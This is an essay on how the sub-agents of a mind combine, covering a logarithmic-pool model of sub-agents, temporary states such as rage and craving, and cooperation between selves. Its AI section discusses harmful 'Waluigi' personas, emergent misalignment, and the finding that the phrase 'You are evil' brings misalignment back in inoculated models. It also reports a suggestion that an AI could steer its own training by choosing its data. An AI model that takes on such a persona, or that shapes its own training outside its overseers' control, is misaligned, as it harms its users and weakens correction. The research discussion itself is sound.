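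A defender of merging can reply that people who really value logs in proportion to their number should accept a risk of getting none if they get more on average. Suppose the agent can spend a day bringing in either 12 logs for one neighbour or 10 for the other, and each neighbour is equally likely to be the one who is easier to supply. If the agent always divides the day equally, each neighbour gets 6 logs or 5, for an average of 5.5. If it gives their utilities equal weight, it spends the whole day on whoever is easier to supply, so each neighbour has an even chance of 12 logs or none, for an average of 6. Both should therefore prefer the merger before they know which of them is easier to supply.

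If extra logs matter less the more someone has, maximizing the weighted sum splits the logs between the neighbours, even without a separate concern for fairness. Suppose each neighbour's utility is the square root of their number of logs, and there are 100 to share. Equal weights give 50 each, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 69 to Vera and 31 to Tom. The all-or-nothing results come from assuming that value is proportional to quantity, but few people value large amounts of anything that way.

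These replies work if the neighbours can verify each other's utilities and enforce the merger. Otherwise each has a reason to exaggerate how much logs matter to them, and whoever gets nothing has a reason to back out. A tiny difference in how much it takes to supply each neighbour can also decide who gets nothing. They can avoid some of these problems by having Vera divide the logs into two piles and Tom choose one. Vera then does best to make the piles equal, and neither needs to know the other's utility function. But each loses the extra half log they could expect from the merger.

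Ngo calls his proposal speculative and vague. It assumes that goals can act like agents that understand their situation, which he finds more plausible for broad worldviews than for low-level goals. It also assumes that bargaining among an agent's goals can influence how those goals develop. An AI system might have no such influence if its training changed it without its consent, though Ngo thinks it could gain some, for example by choosing its own training data.

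Binding agreements between goals are the hardest part to explain, because nothing outside the agent enforces them. A later version of the agent may be far better informed than the version that made a promise, and may have to give up a great deal to keep it. Ngo tentatively answers that someone who breaks the commitments of their past selves can hardly expect their future selves to keep theirs. This gives the present self a reason to keep an old promise only if it wants something from its future self.

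## A model in which every sub-agent must gain

A composite agent would be easier to hold together if each of its parts did better inside it than alone. In a paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Lee and colleagues, including Ngo, who proposed coalitional agency, use a mathematical model to work out when this is possible. They built the model for neural networks, but it applies to any agent that we can describe by the probabilities of the outcomes it produces.

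### Agents as probability distributions

In the model, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, none of which has a probability of zero. A hungry agent, for example, gives a high probability to outcomes in which it eats. The agent's utility for an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome:

*u*ᵢ(*o*) = log *P*ᵢ(*o*)

These utilities are all negative, and the more probable the outcome, the closer its utility is to zero.

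A composite agent is also a probability distribution. Its sub-agents have weights that sum to one, and there are two ways to combine them:

- A linear pool takes the weighted average of the sub-agents' probabilities. This is the same as picking one sub-agent at random, with the weights as chances, and letting it decide alone.
- A logarithmic pool raises each sub-agent's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them so that they sum to one over all outcomes.

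The logarithmic pool amounts to Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, converted back into probabilities. It gives every sub-agent something close to a veto, because it multiplies their probabilities together and one very small probability makes the whole product small.

The welfare gap measures what sub-agent *i* gains by joining a pool *P*:

Δᵢ = *E*ₚ[log *P*ᵢ] − *E*ₚᵢ[log *P*ᵢ]

The first term is the sub-agent's expected utility when the pool determines the outcome, and the second is its expected utility when its own distribution does. A pool is strictly unanimous if every sub-agent's gap is positive.

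### A pool from which both sub-agents gain

Suppose a person has two sub-agents, a painter and a footballer, with different preferences for a free evening. The painter would like to paint and the footballer to play football, but both would most like to see friends. The table gives their probabilities and the two pools with equal weights.

| Outcome | Painter | Footballer | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
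|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.1505 |
| Play football | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.1505 |
| See friends | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.953 | 0.699 |

In the logarithmic pool, painting and football each have a weight of √(0.3 × 0.001), or about 0.0173, before normalization, and seeing friends has a weight of 0.699. The three weights add up to about 0.734, and dividing each by that total gives the figures in the table. The painter's expected utility is −0.6184 under its own distribution and −0.5327 under the pool, so it gains about 0.086, and by symmetry the footballer gains the same amount.

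Both sub-agents gain because each nearly vetoes the other's hobby, and most of the probability this frees goes to seeing friends, which both already favour. The painter loses most of its chance to paint, but it values seeing friends more.

Under the linear pool, each sub-agent loses about 0.853, mostly because an outcome it gave a 0.1 per cent chance now has a 15 per cent chance.

Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool of different sub-agents is never strictly unanimous. Suppose the random draw picks the painter, so the outcome follows the painter's distribution. No distribution gives that outcome a higher expected log-probability than the painter's own, so the sub-agents' weighted average utility is at most what the painter would get alone. The same is true whichever sub-agent the draw picks. Averaged over all the draws, the sub-agents' weighted average gain therefore can't be positive,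 so if one sub-agent gains, another must lose.

### Exact opposition and complete agreement

We can see what happens to exact opponents by raising all the probabilities in any distribution *P*₁ to a power *t* and rescaling them to sum to one. A power above 1 makes the likely outcomes even likelier. A power between 0 and 1 evens out the probabilities, a power of 0 makes them all equal, and a negative power reverses their order. In one of their proofs, Lee and colleagues show that the expected value of log *P*₁ under the new distribution always rises with *t*, unless *P*₁ is uniform, meaning it gives every outcome the same probability. An agent with the distribution *P*₁ therefore does better as *t* increases.

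Now suppose a second agent is exactly opposed to the first, with *P*₂ proportional to 1/*P*₁. Its utilities are the negatives of the first agent's, apart from a constant. The logarithmic pool is proportional to

*P*₁^*w*₁ × (1/*P*₁)^*w*₂ = *P*₁^(*w*₁ − *w*₂)

Alone, the first agent has a power of 1. In the pool, the power is *w*₁ − *w*₂, which is less than 1 whenever the second agent has any weight, so the first agent loses. The second agent wants the power as low as possible. Alone, it has a power of −1, and the pool's power is higher whenever the first agent has any weight, so the second agent loses too.

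For example, if *P*₁ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), then *P*₂ is (1/9, 2/9, 2/3).

| Weights | Power | Pool | First agent's gap | Second agent's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | −0.44 | −0.52 |
| ¾ and ¼ | ½ | (0.473, 0.334, 0.193) | −0.19 | −0.77 |

When two exact opponents have equal weights, their utilities cancel and the pool chooses at random. Exact opponents avoid a loss only if both are uniform, which means neither cares what happens.

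Complete agreement doesn't produce strict unanimity either. Suppose *P*₂ is proportional to *P*₁ squared. The two agents then rank every lottery the same way, since the second agent's utilities are twice the first's plus a constant. With equal weights, the pool is proportional to *P*₁ raised to the power 1.5. The first agent gains because the pool is more concentrated on its favourite outcomes than *P*₁ is, but the second loses because the pool is less concentrated on them than *P*₂ is. In the usual theory, these would be the same preferences in different units, but here they belong to two different agents because the unit of utility determines how strongly an agent concentrates on its favourite outcomes.

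This also explains why strict unanimity is impossible when there are only two outcomes. Two agents who care about the result either favour the same outcome and agree completely, or favour different outcomes and are exactly opposed. Suppose one agent gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 0.786. The less decided agent gains about 0.075, but the more decided one loses about 0.250.

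With three or more outcomes, two agents can agree in part, as the painter and the footballer do. Lee and colleagues extend the example to any number of sub-agents. Each sub-agent assigns a small probability ε to its own private outcome, a far smaller probability to the others' private outcomes, and nearly all the rest to one outcome that they share. For any weights that don't give one sub-agent complete control, the pool is strictly unanimous if ε is small enough.

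### Strict unanimity requires common ground

Lee and colleagues also prove that no agent gains by exchanging its own distribution for the uniform one, which gives every outcome an equal chance. If a pool is strictly unanimous, every sub-agent strictly prefers the pool to its own distribution, and therefore to the uniform one as well. The sub-agents have common ground because they all share this preference for the pool over the uniform distribution.

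For some groups of sub-agents, no choice of weights makes the pool strictly unanimous. Lee and colleagues prove this using one sub-agent for each outcome, which strongly favours that outcome. Suppose there are three outcomes and three sub-agents, each with a different favourite, to which it gives a probability of 0.98, and it gives the other two outcomes 0.01 each. The three utilities add up to the same number for every outcome, as they did for the three siblings who wanted one house. No lottery can therefore raise all three expected utilities above what the uniform lottery gives, so the pool can't be strictly unanimous.

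### Splitting a sub-agent

Sub-agents may have sub-agents of their own. Lee and colleagues prove that we can write any distribution without zeros as a logarithmic pool of as many different sub-agents as we like. If we replace a sub-agent with parts that pool to the same distribution, and divide its weight among them in proportion to their weights in that smaller pool, the larger pool's distribution doesn't change.

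The parts may still lose when the whole gains. Suppose the painter consists of two parts with equal weights. Relative to the other outcomes, one part gives seeing friends a tenth of the probability that the painter does, and the other gives it ten times as much.

| | Paint | Play football | See friends | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.699 | 0.086 |
| Solitary part | 0.809 | 0.003 | 0.188 | −1.23 |
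| Sociable part | 0.041 | 0.0001 | 0.959 | −0.15 |

The solitary part loses because the evening will almost certainly be spent with friends. The sociable part loses because the pool makes football more than a hundred times more likely than that part would, which outweighs the much smaller chance of painting. The painter as a whole still gains. So whether every sub-agent in a mind gains depends on how finely we divide the mind, and we can't tell which division is right from the distribution that describes its behaviour.

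Exact copies of a sub-agent have the same gap as the original. But we can't in general make several copies of a fixed composite agent and alter each slightly so that all of them gain. To first order, the weighted average of their gains is zero, so if some gain, others lose.

### What joining is compared with

The welfare gap compares the pool with a situation in which the sub-agent's own distribution determines what happens. Two sub-agents of one person can't both be in that situation, because the person has only one evening to spend. In bargaining theory, the comparison would be with the disagreement point, which might be a coin toss, a stalemate or a lawsuit.

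This difference can reverse the conclusion. Ines and Paul valued houses A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0 and at 0, 8 and 10. To turn these utilities into probabilities, we have to choose a unit. If we divide them by ten, exponentiate them and rescale the results to sum to 1, Ines has the distribution (0.46, 0.37, 0.17), and Paul has the reverse. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is about (0.30, 0.40, 0.30). On the original scale, Ines's expected utility is about 7.57 under her own distribution and 6.21 under the pool. Paul's figures are the same, so both lose, and they would lose with any other unit too.

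But if the alternative is a coin toss to choose which of them decides, each can expect only about 6.12, and the pool is slightly better for both. Choosing house B would give each 8, which is more than either gets in the pool or alone. The model leaves out this mutual gain because it covers only pools, not every lottery the two could agree on.

The comparison can also make joining look too attractive. When the painter acts alone, it sees friends only 69.9 per cent of the time, whereas an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would always see friends, since that outcome has the highest utility. The painter would gain about 0.260 by always seeing friends, three times the 0.086 it gains by joining the footballer. It would gain about 0.129 just by squaring its own probabilities and rescaling them. So joining is a real gain by the model's definition, but the painter could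 gain more without a partner.

### Whether predicting an outcome means wanting it

Lee and colleagues offer two reasons for treating log-probability as utility. They draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and then acts to make those predictions come true. They also point out that training a language model maximises the log-probability it gives to the text in the training data.

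The first reason applies better to predictions about one's own actions than to predictions about the world. Someone who expects to have toast tomorrow probably wants toast, but a forecaster can expect a flood without wanting one. A language model that continues a murderer's speech may likewise give violent words a high probability just because murderers in novels talk that way.

A difference between training and the welfare gap weakens the second reason. Training scores a model on text that people have already written, so the model does best by matching how often people write each thing. The welfare gap scores an agent on outcomes drawn from its own distribution or the pool's, so the agent would do best by always producing its most probable outcome. A model can therefore do very well in training and still fall well short of the highest utility that Lee and colleagues assign to it.

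Before making this assumption, they prove a more general theorem in which an agent's wishes can differ from its predictions. Their construction works even with two agents and two outcomes. Suppose two rival football fans are both pessimists, and each is 90 per cent sure that the other's team will win. Each values a win at 1 and a loss at 0. Pooling their forecasts with equal weights gives each team an even chance, so each fan's expected utility rises from 0.1 to 0.5. By the model's definition both fans gain, although they want opposite results. Pooling makes their forecasts more hopeful but doesn't affect the match. As with the duellists, the apparent agreement comes from differences in belief. Strict unanimity therefore implies common ground only if each agent's predictions express its wishes.

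### Helpful personas and their opposites

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's hostile counterpart in Nintendo's video games. After developers train a language model to be helpful, users may find it easier to make it behave in the opposite way, for example through role-play. Lee and colleagues treat the language model as a logarithmic pool of personas, including a benevolent Luigi and an antagonistic Waluigi.

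They call two personas anti-aligned if one tends to give unusually low probabilities to outcomes that the other gives unusually high probabilities. Developers often require training to leave a model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, so that it keeps its other abilities. If training under this constraint increases Luigi's weight, something must offset Luigi's extra influence.

Suppose each unit of weight on Luigi moves the model by 1 in Luigi's direction, each unit on Waluigi moves it by −1, and weight on a neutral persona has no effect in that direction. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.1 and only the neutral persona can lose weight, Waluigi's weight must also rise by 0.1, and the neutral persona's must fall by 0.2. But if another helpful persona also moves the model by 1 per unit of weight, taking 0.1 from that persona offsets Luigi's increase, and Waluigi's weight can stay the same.

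The theorem therefore shows that strengthening Luigi must either weaken other personas aligned with it or strengthen anti-aligned ones. Lee and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that strengthening Luigi induces Waluigi. They support it with a case in which Waluigi is the only anti-aligned persona and no other persona loses weight. But that case can't occur. The weights must sum to one, so Waluigi's would have to fall as Luigi's rose. Both changes would push the model towards Luigi, so its behaviour could not stay almost the same.

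The theorem also doesn't show that the model becomes easier to corrupt. It assumes that overall behaviour barely changes, and it doesn't describe what happens when a user later tries to bring Waluigi out.

### Bringing out a harmful persona before suppressing it

Lee and colleagues' second result for language models is that bringing out Waluigi can let a small change to the model reduce the probability of harmful outcomes more than a change of the same size could before. They assume that training can move the model only in directions that its existing personas provide. Bringing out Waluigi adds a new direction, so training can then move the model away from Waluigi. The result holds if this reduces harm in a way that no combination of the old directions could.

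The effects of perpendicular directions combine by Pythagoras's theorem. If the best change using the old directions reduces the probability of harm by 3 units, and a change of the same size in the new direction reduces it by 4, the best combined change of that size reduces it by 5.

Lee and colleagues prove this only to first order, ignoring effects that become negligible when changes are small. The proof doesn't require the new direction to come from a malevolent persona, and a new benevolent persona would help just as much if it had the same relation to harmful outcomes. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that bringing Waluigi out may itself make the model more harmful for a time or use up some of the permitted change. Bringing Waluigi out adds nothing if the existing personas already provide every relevant direction.

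They report no experiments on either result. They call their analysis a theoretical baseline and say the personas need not correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network. In their summary for general readers, they say only that suppressing the opposing direction "can theoretically be more effective" than reinforcing good behaviour.

Other researchers have found something like personas in real models. Emergent misalignment is when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening this feature made the misbehaviour more or less common. This supports the idea that training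 changes how much influence different personas have, but it doesn't show that they combine as a logarithmic pool.

Further training on good examples can also be enough to suppress misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained a misaligned model on secure code. By their main measure, it was aligned again after 35 steps, although some other misbehaviour took much longer to decline. Harmful training had already brought out the misbehaviour in this model, so we can't tell from this result whether bringing it out made it easier to remove.

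The closest experiment to that question is in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which trained models from scratch on data containing different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but standard methods then reduced their toxicity more easily. Their internal representation of toxicity was also less entangled with other features, which resembles the new direction in Lee and colleagues' proof. But too much toxic text could make toxicity harder to control. The experiment also changed what the models learned from the beginning, whereas the theorem is about small changes to a finished model.

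In inoculation prompting, developers instruct a model to show a bad trait while they train it on examples that contain the trait, then leave out the instruction when people use the model. In a test reported in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training examples were playful and brief. When the instruction asked for brevity, the model learned to be almost as playful as it would have without the instruction, but hardly any briefer. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), earlier research found that inoculation tends to work better when the instruction brings out the trait more strongly.

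But inoculation doesn't remove the trait. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. When tested without such an instruction, they showed no emergent misalignment, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought it back. Even an instruction to write secure code brought some of it back.

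## Acting against long-run values in a temporary state

People often act out of character while angry, drunk or in pain, and return to normal afterwards. A man who ends a friendship in a rage is an example, and his case seems to show that cooperation doesn't need common ground.

Suppose a man learns that his friend has given away a secret, hours before a dinner they had already arranged. He goes to the dinner in anger. After twenty years of friendship, he knows which remark will be unforgivable, and he waits to make it until others can hear. His calmer self supplied almost everything the plan relies on, including the booking, the memories and the friend's trust, but that calmer self wants to keep the friendship. So it seems that one agent can act effectively on utilities of opposite sign, with no common ground between the selves that hold them.

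In *Out of Control*, the economist Loewenstein (1996) argues that what he calls visceral factors often lead people to act against their long-term interests while fully aware of it. These factors include hunger, pain, sexual desire, drug craving and emotions such as anger. They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and they change how much a person wants particular things. Loewenstein cites Charlie T, a former heroin addict who, after a long period without heroin, rushed out to find some even though he knew at the time that it would be a disaster for him.

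A person's selves at two different times conflict only if they rank the same outcomes, at the same date, in opposite ways. A desire can come and go without such a conflict. Someone who wants dinner at seven but not at three has consistent preferences if, at three, they already want to have dinner at seven. A temporary state can cause a conflict by changing how much weight the person gives to things that both selves value, or by making one self want to destroy something the other values.

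### Changing the weights

Even the passing of time can change the weights. Psychologists often describe how people value delayed rewards with a hyperbolic formula, which in its simplest form is

value = reward / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose someone can have either 50 on a certain day or 80 the day after.

| When the person compares them | Value of the 50 | Value of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Five days before the 50 is due | 50/6 = 8.3 | 80/7 = 11.4 |
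| One day before | 50/2 = 25 | 80/3 = 26.7 |
| On the day | 50/1 = 50 | 80/2 = 40 |

The person plans to wait for the 80 but takes the 50 when it is due. The preference changes 16 hours before then. It would never change if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same proportion. For example, if every day halved the value, the 50 would always be worth a quarter more than the 80.

The psychologist George Ainslie found reversals like this in people. Many of his subjects preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months, but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Experimenters had already found such reversals in rats and pigeons.

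The earlier and later selves in the table disagree about which reward to take, but they have plenty of common ground. Both prefer either reward to nothing, and both would prefer the 80 if the two rewards arrived on the same day. Both would rather have 70 on the earlier day than either of the two rewards. Five days beforehand, the 70 is worth 11.7, slightly more than the 80, and on the day itself it is worth 70, more than either reward.

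Loewenstein doubts that delay explains most impulsive behaviour. He suggests that hunger makes people impatient for food but not for money that can't buy food. Bakeries tempt customers by piping the smell of biscuits into shopping malls, though the smell doesn't make the biscuits available any sooner. He also cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited. They found it harder to wait when either treat was in front of them, but a photograph of the treats helped. Loewenstein concludes that an immediate reward is especially tempting when its nearness arouses an appetite.

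On his account, too, the person can value the same things throughout. Strong craving makes everything unrelated to the drug seem less important, and he quotes a report that during binges, cocaine addicts lose interest in food, sleep, money and the people they love. But giving no weight to your family is different from wanting to lose them. So even an addict who thinks only of cocaine doesn't have exactly the opposite preferences to a sober self who wants to avoid the drug and keep the family. If the sober self cares more about the family than about avoiding the drug, both would rather have the cocaine and the family than neither.

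### Reversing the ranking

An angry person who wants something destroyed may still be giving new weights to old concerns, although anger looks like a better candidate for a complete reversal because, as Loewenstein observes, it gives people a taste for aggression. Suppose a man cares about both his friendship and getting even, and can get even only by ending the friendship. When he is calm, the friendship is worth 6 to him and getting even is worth 1, so he keeps his friend. When he is enraged, the friendship is worth 2 and getting even is worth 9, so he ends it. He values both things in both states, and in either state he would prefer to get even without losing his friend.

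We can therefore ask whether the enraged man would accept revenge that left the friendship intact. If he would, only the weights have changed, but if he would refuse because he wants the friendship itself destroyed, his ranking has reversed.

Even then, the two selves usually have some common ground. Suppose the man works with his friend, so a public scene could also get him dismissed.

| Outcome | Calm | Enraged |
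|---|---|---|
| Friendship lasts, he keeps his job | 10 | 1 |
| Friendship lasts, he loses his job | 6 | 0 |
| Friendship ends, he keeps his job | 4 | 10 |
| Friendship ends, he loses his job | 0 | 9 |

The two selves have opposite preferences about the friendship, but both want him to keep his job. Rage seldom makes a man exactly opposed to his calm self, because he would also have to want to lose his job, crash his car on the way to dinner and be ill the next day, all in proportion to how much his calm self wants to avoid these things.

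The two selves therefore have some common ground, because they share a preference about the job. But that preference gives the calm man no reason to want the friendship to end. The counterexample can still be stated in a weaker form, in which one self carries out a plan that the other has no reason to support.

### Preferences before, during and after labour

The best-known evidence for such changes comes from childbirth. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women about anaesthesia before, during and after labour. Before labour, most wanted to avoid it. Most changed their minds once they were in pain, but about a month after the birth their preferences had shifted back towards avoiding it.

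Christensen-Szalanski explained the women's change of mind during labour by hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein objects that hyperbolic discounting should have led some women to change their minds as labour approached, but none did so before it began. Women who had previously given birth also changed their minds, which makes it harder to argue that they were simply discovering how painful labour is. The women's return to their earlier preference also counts against that explanation, although they may have begun to forget the pain.

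A larger survey found a similar pattern. *Survey of the Factors Associated with a Woman's Choice* (Harkins, Carvalho and colleagues, 2010) questioned 302 women at a Californian hospital the day after they gave birth. Of the 243 who had received an epidural, 53 rated their desire for one before labour at 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another 43 women gave the same score and did not have an epidural, so more than half of the women who reported no desire for one before labour had one anyway. But the women were recalling their earlier wishes after the birth, and Harkins and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital may have offered epidurals by default.

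These women probably changed how much weight they gave to things they had valued all along. A woman who hopes to avoid an epidural doesn't want pain for its own sake. Among the 302 women, the most common worry about epidurals was the risk to themselves, and that worry can persist during labour while relief from pain becomes more important. *Factors associated with women's preferences for labor epidural analgesia in Singapore* reports on 250 women questioned late in pregnancy. Of the 121 who did not want an epidural or were unsure, 82 still had a favourable or neutral opinion of it.

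### What an extra dose is worth

Badger, Bickel and colleagues (2007), in *Altered states*, measured how craving changes the value of a drug. For eight weeks they studied 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. The participants made real choices between cash and an extra dose. They made some of these choices just before a scheduled dose, when they were craving, and others just after it, when they were not. Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, gives the median values.

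| State when choosing | When the extra dose would arrive | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a dose | In five days | $35 |
| Craving | In five days | $60 |
| Craving | Immediately | $75 |

The first two rows differ only in the person's current state, which changes the value by $25. The last two differ only in the delay, which changes it by $15. The experiment was small, but it suggests that craving affects choices even when the delay stays the same.

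Going by these medians, a participant in either state would choose an extra dose in five days over $30, but would choose $70 over the dose. The choice depends on the state only when the offer is between $35 and $60. The state therefore changes how much weight participants give the dose without reversing their values. Their long-run values also did not reject the drug, since buprenorphine was part of their treatment.

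*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* (Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether craving makes everything more attractive or mainly things connected with the drug. The study included 29 patients on methadone, a heroin substitute. Each patient bid between $0 and $15 for snacks and household items, both soon after a dose and about a day after one. The researchers chose the items so that those that reminded a patient of drugs were no more desirable in general than the rest. They then held an auction for one randomly chosen item, which gave patients a reason to bid honestly.

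When patients craved opioids more, they bid more for items that reminded them of drugs, and the effect was stronger for larger quantities. Biernacki and colleagues conclude that craving multiplies the value of whatever people associate with the drug. Multiplying a positive value by a positive number can change which of two goods a person chooses, but it can't make them want to avoid a good they wanted before.

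None of these experiments shows a person wanting something for its own sake that they would hate at other times. The evidence for temporary changes in weights is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a complete reversal, which the enraged man is supposed to illustrate.

### How well people predict their other states

Loewenstein argues that people who are calm or comfortable underestimate how strongly pain, hunger or craving will affect them, an error known as the hot-cold empathy gap. The gap can also work in the opposite direction, because people in a strong state tend to choose for the future as though the state will last. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), participants chose between fruit and junk food to receive a week later. Their current hunger influenced their choices, even though it was no guide to how hungry they would be then.

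Attempts to reproduce effects of this kind have had mixed results. An earlier study found that adults who were thirsty from eating pretzels tended to predict that they would want water the next day. Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate this in *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow*. They made some of 198 adults thirsty, then asked all of them to choose pretzels or water for the next day. About 20 per cent of each group, thirsty and not thirsty, chose pretzels. In a separate group of 63 people who had not been made thirsty, 32 per cent chose pretzels. Most people seem to prefer water anyway, so the original result may have had little to do with thirst.

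Later experiments on sexual arousal have also found weaker effects than Loewenstein's work might suggest. In 2006, he and Dan Ariely reported that arousal made men more willing to take sexual risks and to behave coercively. *Love on the Brain* repeated the experiment with 91 men and women and found a smaller effect on sexual decisions. Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2017), in *Arousal and economic decision making*, found that arousing images had a negligible effect on people's impatience and choice of snacks.

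These results suggest that a temporary state has to be fairly strong, and relevant to the choice, before it makes sense to speak of a separate self with different preferences. They don't show that strong states have little effect, because mild thirst and a few pictures are much weaker than labour pain or opioid withdrawal.

### Whether the calm man takes part

The argument for common ground begins with the claim that cooperating means following a joint plan. The calm man and the enraged man both planned to go to dinner, but the calm man intended a pleasant evening and never intended to end the friendship. Bratman's conditions for shared intention require each of them to intend to end it, so they don't share that intention.

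The enraged man is not cooperating with his calm self when he uses the memories and reputation for kindness that his calm self provided. The calm man provided them for other purposes and would have withheld them if he had known how his enraged self would use them. Similarly, a burglar who climbs into a house using a ladder the owner left in the garden is not cooperating with the owner.

A burglar and a householder are two people, whereas the enraged man is using his own memories and his own voice. This is a good reason to hold him responsible for what he does, but it doesn't make his calm self a willing partner. The two selves can cooperate only if we treat them as two agents, and then we have to ask what each of them agreed to.

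The next step in the argument is that each party follows a plan only if its own preferences favour doing so. The case would refute this if the calm man took part against his own preferences, but he doesn't take part, because the enraged man has taken control and acts on his own preferences. If the calm man did contribute because he preferred the plan to what would otherwise happen, both selves would prefer the plan to that alternative, and they would have common ground.

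This reply may seem to make the argument true by definition, since it counts only willing contributions as cooperation. We could instead say that a party cooperates whenever someone else uses what it has provided. The calm man would then be cooperating without common ground, but so would the owner of the ladder when a burglar uses it. Few people who say that cooperation requires common ground use the word that loosely.

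The case does refute the claim that a person can act effectively only if their selves at different times agree. The enraged man needs knowledge, a working body and a current ranking to act on, but he can get the knowledge and the body from an earlier self whose ranking he rejects.

But he can do this only with plans he can finish before he calms down. An unforgivable remark takes a few seconds, but ending a business partnership might take months of meetings with lawyers, and he would soon be relying on his calm self not to cancel them. The plan would then continue only if his calm self also preferred to go on, perhaps because he had come to distrust his partner or because backing out would be humiliating.

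Loewenstein describes sales methods that take advantage of temporary strong feelings. High-pressure salespeople insist that someone else will buy the car if the customer doesn't buy it today, and some groups press newcomers to sign up at the first meeting instead of thinking it over at home. He suggests they do this because they know the feelings will fade. There would be less need to hurry if people in a temporary state could count on their later selves to cooperate.

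### When the long-run self gives permission

When calm, people are sometimes willing to supply what they will use in a temporary state, because they often foresee such states and allow for them. Suppose Leila is deciding whether to go to a party where she expects to get drunk. She knows that once drunk, she will want to stay much later than she now thinks wise.

| Outcome | Leila sober | Leila drunk |
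|---|---|---|
| Goes and leaves at midnight | 10 | 5 |
| Goes and leaves at three | 6 | 10 |
| Stays at home | 4 | 0 |

Sober Leila wants to leave the party at midnight, but she would rather stay until three than miss it. If she goes, knowing she will probably stay until three once drunk, and books a taxi for then, she is willingly contributing to her drunk self's evening. This looks like real cooperation between selves who disagree about when to leave, but it depends on their shared preference for going to the party, so it supports the argument for common ground.

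Some women plan for labour in a similar way. One woman in *Qualitative exploration of women's experiences of intramuscular pethidine or remifentanil patient-controlled analgesia* had been determined to avoid an epidural in an earlier labour but ended up having one. The next time, she decided to keep an open mind. If she asked for pain relief during that labour, she would be making a choice she had deliberately left open beforehand.

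When a temporary state completely reverses a person's values, it is harder to show that he permitted what he does in it. A man who often loses his temper with his brother may still go to a family dinner because he thinks a pleasant evening is worth a one-in-ten chance of a quarrel. He accepts that risk, but he would remove it if he could. By attending, he willingly contributes to the dinner as a whole, but he contributes to the quarrel only in the sense that a driver who accepts the risk of an accident contributes to the accident.

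The empathy gap also makes some permissions less meaningful. Loewenstein describes recovering addicts who believe they can use a little of a drug without relapsing, and soon return to their old habits. Such a person agrees to one dose because he expects to stop there. Once he is craving, he takes that dose as the first of many. Both selves favour the first dose, but the earlier self would have refused it if he had predicted the relapse, so their agreement resembles the spurious unanimity of the duellists.

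People may also misjudge afterwards why they acted. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports that people who are not currently tired or hungry underestimate how much such states influenced what they or others did in the past. Once calm, a man may therefore conclude that he had good reasons for an angry outburst. If he then decides not to apologise, he is willingly standing by what he did, but partly because he misunderstands why he did it.

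When someone refuses permission for what they do in a temporary state, their behaviour afterwards tends to show it. A comment on the essay *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict* describes someone who gets drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning. Their wish to be productive then gives them a reason to prevent future drinking, and their wish for immediate fun involves too little concern for the future to outweigh that reason. Leila, by contrast, may be quite happy when sober to go to the next party.

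### Whether a temporary preference is a value

So far the enraged man's preference has counted as real, but it may rest on a mistake. Suppose his friend never gave away the secret. He wants to end the friendship only because, while enraged, he falsely believes his friend betrayed him. Whether enraged or calm, he may think that only a loyal friend is worth keeping. His values would then be the same in both states, with only his beliefs differing, and the apparent reversal would disappear as soon as he learned the truth.

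Craving can drive a person towards something he doesn't think is good. Charlie T knew that taking heroin was a terrible idea even as he looked for it. Loewenstein distinguishes the value a person's behaviour implies from the value the person considers to be in his own interest, and argues that the gap between them widens as a visceral factor such as craving intensifies. Charlie's preferences reversed if his utility function represents his behaviour, but if it represents his judgment of what is desirable, they did not reverse and he failed to act on them.

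Brain research gives some support to this distinction. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach found that the pleasure people take in something and their motivation to pursue it come from separate brain networks. *Liking versus Wanting*, a philosophical essay on these findings, argues that people commonly form new goals without expecting anything of value from achieving them. If craving works this way, someone with a craving may have a goal that doesn't express any value.

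Loewenstein adds that a visceral factor at its most intense can prevent people from making decisions. Many drivers, for example, fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. They aren't acting on any values, so they aren't an example of a self that acts on different values. The counterexample therefore needs a state that is strong enough to change what a person prefers but weak enough that the person can still plan.

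Rage can meet this condition, since an enraged man may know all the facts, sincerely judge that a friendship is worthless, and carefully plan to end it. We can't dismiss his judgment as an error just because he will change his mind next week. His long-run values are, by definition, the ones he holds before and after the rage and endorses on reflection, but they aren't necessarily better informed.

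In Badger and colleagues' study, participants who had just taken a dose valued an extra one much less than those who were craving. Yet the extra dose would arrive in five days, when their next scheduled dose would be overdue and they could expect to be craving. This suggests that those who had just taken a dose failed to appreciate how they would feel, so people were probably better judges of this particular choice while craving.

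## How a person's earlier and later selves can cooperate

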